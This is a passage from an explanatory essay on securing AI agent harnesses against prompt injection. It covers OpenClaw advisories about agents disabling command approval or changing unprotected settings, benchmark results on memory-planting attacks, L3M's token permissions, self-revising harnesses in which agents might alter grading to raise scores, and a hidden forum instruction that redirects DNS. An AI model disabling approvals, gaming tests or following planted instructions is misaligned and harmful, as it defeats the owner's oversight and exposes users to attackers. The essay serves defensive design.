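According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41349* (2026), version 2026.3.28 fixed a flaw that let an agent turn off command approval without the user's knowledge. OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) describes a gap in the tool's guard that left several of the operator's settings unprotected; version 2026.4.20 fixed it. Version 2026.4.23 fixed a flaw that OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026) attributes to an incomplete list of forbidden settings.

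The fix in 2026.4.20 lengthened the list of protected settings. The developers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), names the sandbox policy and MCP server configuration among the settings that the earlier guard missed. If OpenClaw's version numbers are dates, as they appear to be, the longer list lasted three days. In the next advisory, OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), the developers explain that they maintained the list by hand and it had not kept up with the configuration. An attacker's changes could also survive a restart. None of these advisories mentions an attack on a real user.

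The developers rated the flaw fixed in 2026.4.20 as medium and the one fixed in 2026.4.23 as high, although both required the same owner-only tool. They justified the higher rating by saying that the model is not a trusted party and that the guard was the explicit boundary between it and the operator. This fits OpenClaw's general policy, which is usually to take no action on reports of prompt injection that don't involve bypassing a policy, login or sandbox.

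Version 2026.4.23 replaced the forbidden list with a list of permitted settings. An agent could change a few prompt and model settings, and whether someone must mention it before it answers in a group chat. The tool rejected all other changes. Even the permitted changes may still be risky, because prompt settings can work like an instruction file, and an agent that responds to every message in a group takes in more text from strangers.

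OpenClaw has since removed the gateway tool's actions for writing configuration, according to its *Tool and agent permissions*. Agents now request lasting changes through a separate tool, and OpenClaw translates each request into a typed operation, a predefined change with fixed kinds of arguments. A person has to approve the change in a restricted session, but permitted changes need no approval in a session with Full Access, which the documentation also lists as a default. A manipulated agent can therefore still change some configuration in Full Access sessions, though the sandbox and other limits still apply. OpenClaw also still has a tool for creating scheduled jobs that outlast the conversation, and these jobs count as configuration under the functional definition.

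### Why a permitted list fails more safely

VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.23* classifies the last of these flaws as "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", a standard category of software weakness. The mistake is common because a list of forbidden settings has to cover settings that other developers haven't added yet.

Suppose each monthly release adds two dangerous settings, and the developers remember to forbid each one with probability 95%. After a year there are 24 such settings, and the chance that the developers have missed at least one is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. With a permitted list, a setting that everyone forgets stays protected, so the developers can go wrong only by permitting a dangerous one. If they permit three new settings in that year and misjudge each with probability 5%, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. These rates are invented, but the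 difference arises mainly because developers using a permitted list have to be right only about the settings they permit, rather than about every dangerous setting.

Omissions from a permitted list are also easier to notice than omissions from a forbidden list. A user soon complains if the assistant can't change a harmless setting, but when a dangerous setting is missing from a forbidden list, everything appears to work, and the first person to notice may be an attacker. A permitted list can still contain a bad entry, as when Claude Code's developers let the `ping` command run without approval.

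### Configuration that the assistant can only read

An assistant often has to read settings to help with them. The operating system can limit it to read-only access to the configuration files if the harness runs the assistant's tools in a sandbox or under a separate user account. The user changes the files through a menu that runs with the user's own permissions.

The assistant can then find the line that causes a fault and explain it. It can also look up its own permissions, which might have prevented some of the wrong answers the Clubic journalist got about what Claude could do in his house.

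Protection must also cover files that don't exist yet if the harness would load them once created. In one of the Cursor flaws, the assistant could create a new list of tool servers, so the operating system would have had to block new files with that name. A link in a permitted folder can also lead to a file outside it. L3M resolves each path when a tool uses it and refuses to follow such links. A program with more authority may also write to a protected file on the assistant's behalf, as Hardy's compiler did for its user.

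Reading configuration is also risky, because it can contain passwords. OpenClaw restricts its gateway tool to the owner, partly because reading the configuration can expose secrets and details of the host. An L3M agent cannot see the folder that holds its permissions, and a person changes a permission by editing a file there.

### Written rules and enforced ones

Writing a rule into the model's instructions is much easier than enforcing it. The written rule that protected OpenClaw's files blocked most harmful changes, but also most legitimate ones. In *SafeClawBench*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a range of written rules on five models using 600 attacks, 100 of which were attempts to plant something in the assistant's memory.

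The rules for state and memory required the model to treat memory and tool results as context, not instructions, and to block any memory write that would install new rules, credentials, elevated roles or future changes in behaviour. The longest version added a guard that classified each memory write as data or a directive, and the model could save only data.

The percentages below are the share of attacks the model accepted in its written reply. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models had working tools in a sandbox and a program checked for harm.

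| Added instructions | Average of five models | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 | Harmful outcomes in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 9.0% | 44.2% | 124 of 3,000 |
| Which sources take priority | 12.1% | 9.0% | 17.9% | – |
| The same, with state and memory rules | 10.8% | 7.1% | 19.3% | – |
| The same, with checks before each action | 9.1% | 5.8% | 17.0% | 76 of 3,000 |
| Longest version, with the memory guard | 9.2% | 5.8% | 17.2% | 71 of 3,000 |

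Most of the improvement came from telling the model which sources take priority. The state and memory rules lowered the average by another 1.3 percentage points, but Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse with them. These figures cover all six types of attack, so the effect on memory attacks, which succeeded 54.4% of the time when the models had no added instructions, may be larger.

The evidence for the memory guard is even weaker. In an earlier test on three older models, removing the guard from the longest version of the instructions lowered the acceptance rate for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o but raised it for Qwen3-235B. Tian and colleagues don't credit the guard with any improvement, partly because the instructions' length may itself change how a model behaves.

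In the sandbox, the longer instructions reduced harmful outcomes by about 40%. The sandbox runs produced 347 harmful outcomes in total, and in 291 of them the same model with the same instructions had passed the written test. A written refusal is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do once it has tools. The two tests used separate runs and different prompts, so this doesn't prove that anyone misjudged the written replies.

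A file permission would have stopped a forbidden write equally well for all five models. But if the assistant is allowed to edit a file, the permission won't stop it from saving a false refund policy there instead of the customer's real one. Written rules may help in that case, and they seem to have little effect on harmless tasks. In a small check with older models, the success rate on such tasks was 46.6% without added instructions and 46.3% with the state and memory rules. Tian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that assistants need permissions enforced outside the model, along with human approval for irreversible actions.

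### Changes that a person applies

An assistant can draft a new scheduled job or tool server and leave a person to apply it, because no limit on the allowed values would make such a change both safe and useful. Programmers already work this way with pull requests, which propose changes to shared code and show every added and removed line. No program loads the draft until a reviewer accepts it through an account that the assistant can't use, so a manipulated call can write any draft but can't put it into effect.

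Letting agents propose changes for a person to approve restores, in principle, every function that protected configuration removes, including improvements to an agent's own instructions. In L3M, an agent can propose new text for the instructions that several agents share, but only a person can publish it. An agent can also edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but the harness won't run the new version until a person approves it.

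The approval must apply to the exact content that the person read. L3M stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the Makefile and the scripts it calls. After any edit, the fingerprint no longer matches, and L3M will not run the file until a person approves it again. A check like this would have caught the replaced server configuration in the other Cursor flaw. Similarly, a program that changes the configuration through OpenClaw's operator interface has to supply the hash of the version it started from, and the gateway rejects the change if somebody has edited the configuration since.

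The design fails if the channel isn't really separate. An assistant that controls a browser logged in to the user's code-hosting account may be able to accept its own pull request. The design also fails if the reviewer approves out of habit, as many users do with approval prompts. Reviewers may be more careful with pull requests, which don't interrupt other work and let a second person look, but the experiments on approval prompts didn't test that.

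### Tools that an agent writes for itself

L3M also lets agents add tools without asking anyone. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attack has already succeeded and the model does whatever the hostile text says, so this arrangement's safety can't depend on the model's judgement.

When an agent starts, the harness creates a token for each permission the agent has, such as writing in one folder or fetching from certain websites. Only one trusted part of the program can create each kind of token. Every operation on files, the network or other programs requires the matching token as an argument, so a tool without a network token cannot even express a network request.

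Suppose an agent often searches a project for unfinished work, reading one file at a time. It can write a short program that does the whole search and save it in its own folder. When the agent next starts, the harness checks three things:

1. The program uses no language features that could bypass the tokens.
2. The program uses only the kinds of access it declares, such as reading files.
3. The agent's own tokens cover that access.

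If the program passes, it becomes a tool. It runs with the tokens the agent already had, so a manipulated agent can't widen its permissions by writing a new tool. The program may start other agents, but their permissions can't exceed those of the agent that wrote it.

L3M thus protects permissions but gives up statelessness. A tool written under an attacker's influence remains available in later sessions. An agent can also edit its own copy of the instructions at the top of its prompt, so an attacker could probably leave text there that the agent would read at a later start. Eisenach and colleagues have proved properties of individual checks, for example that no agent can grant itself a permission, but they don't claim that a whole session is safe. A person can also grant too much access, such as access to private files together with unrestricted network access.

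The cost measurements used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and every set-up ran Claude Opus 5.

| Set-up | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
| L3M without a shell or self-written tools | 24.3% |

Self-written tools made a difference of one task in 37, which could easily be due to chance. Agents did much worse without the shell. Eisenach and colleagues estimate that agents can do about two thirds of the shell's work without it. Counting single attempts gives a lower figure, since 18 succeeded without the shell and 34 with it. The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell may have other causes, because nobody had tuned L3M for such tasks.

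In another set-up, a second model reviewed each shell call, and the harness would have consulted a person only if the two models continued to disagree. They did so on 2.4% of the reviewed calls. People might attend more carefully to such rare questions than to constant prompts, but the review increased the number of model calls by roughly 85%, and an attacker may be able to mislead the reviewing model too.

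### Revising the harness but not the permissions

Some researchers want agents to revise much more than their tools. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) survey systems that use experience from past tasks to rewrite an agent's prompts, memory and even the harness's code, without changing the model. They argue that the harness strongly affects what a model achieves and that revising it avoids the cost of retraining. People can also read and compare versions of text and code, which is much harder with a model's weights.

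The gains can be large. In a spreadsheet test that Wei and colleagues cite, the small model GPT-5.4-nano's score rose from 29.9% to 77.6% after software revised its harness and wrote skills for it. The larger GPT-5.5 scored 76.2% after a different method improved only its skills. Wei and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't hold costs equal.

Applied strictly, both principles forbid such revisions because they persist and determine what the harness later runs. Wei and colleagues propose a narrower restriction, under which an agent may not change the final scoring of its work or the records behind it, and independent safeguards control its privileges. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), by two researchers at Google, likewise recommends keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox, so that an agent cannot improve its score by altering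 the test.

In practice, permissions are hard to separate from the rest of the harness. Wei and colleagues include sandboxes, permissions and approvals in their definition of a harness, so in their formal model only the scoring is protected from edits. Shah and Kathrotia's list of editable parts includes the code that turns a model's output into sandboxed commands. A bad revision to that code might weaken the sandbox without changing any permissions file. L3M reduces this danger by creating the tokens in code that ordinary agents can't edit.

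Testing a revision before adopting it doesn't remove the danger either. Wei and colleagues derive a rule that accepts a revision only if its measured improvement on *m* fresh tasks exceeds √(2 ln(*KT*/*δ*)/*m*), where *K* is the number of candidates per round, *T* the number of rounds, and *δ* the accepted chance of error. With 5 candidates, 20 rounds, a 5% chance of error and 1,000 fresh tasks per round, the improvement must exceed 12 percentage points. The rule screens out revisions that only seem to help, but a revision that improves ordinary tasks could pass and still include an attacker's instruction that takes effect on one rare request.

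### "Fix my network connection"

Suppose a laptop can't open any websites because it has the wrong address for its DNS server, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The owner asks an assistant to fix the connection. The assistant uses the owner's phone for internet access and looks for advice on a forum, where one post contains hidden instructions.

The DNS address is configuration because it affects where the computer connects. If the settings tool were unrestricted, an attacker who manipulated a call could set the address to their own server, which could direct the owner to fake websites. Browsers would warn about many of these, but other programs may check less strictly. The connection would also work again, so the owner would have little reason to check the setting.

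| Design | What the assistant can do | What a manipulated call could do |
|---|---|---|
| State kept by the harness | look up past tests and the last settings that worked | save a false record that misleads a later repair |
| State wiped after the task | run several tests without repeating any | mislead the rest of this repair |
| Narrow setters | restart Wi-Fi, or return DNS to automatic | cut the connection, or remove a custom DNS server that filters websites |
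| Read-only configuration | find the wrong address and explain it | give a false explanation, or leak the settings if it can send data |
| Draft for a person | write out the exact correction | offer the attacker's address for approval |

Saved test results and readable settings help with the diagnosis but don't repair anything. Using the setter to return DNS to automatic probably would in this case, because most home routers supply a working DNS address automatically and the attacker can't choose that address. A designer could therefore let the assistant read the settings and return DNS to automatic, but require a draft for any other change.

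An employer's network may need a particular DNS address, so the owner would have to approve a draft of the change. But an owner who asked for help with the connection is unlikely to know whether the address is right. The harness can compare it with addresses that the employer or well-known providers publish, and warn the owner if none match.

The harness can also save the old settings, apply the new ones and switch back unless the owner confirms within two minutes that the connection works. This protects the owner from a mistake that cuts off the connection, but not from a switch to an attacker's DNS server, because the connection would still work.
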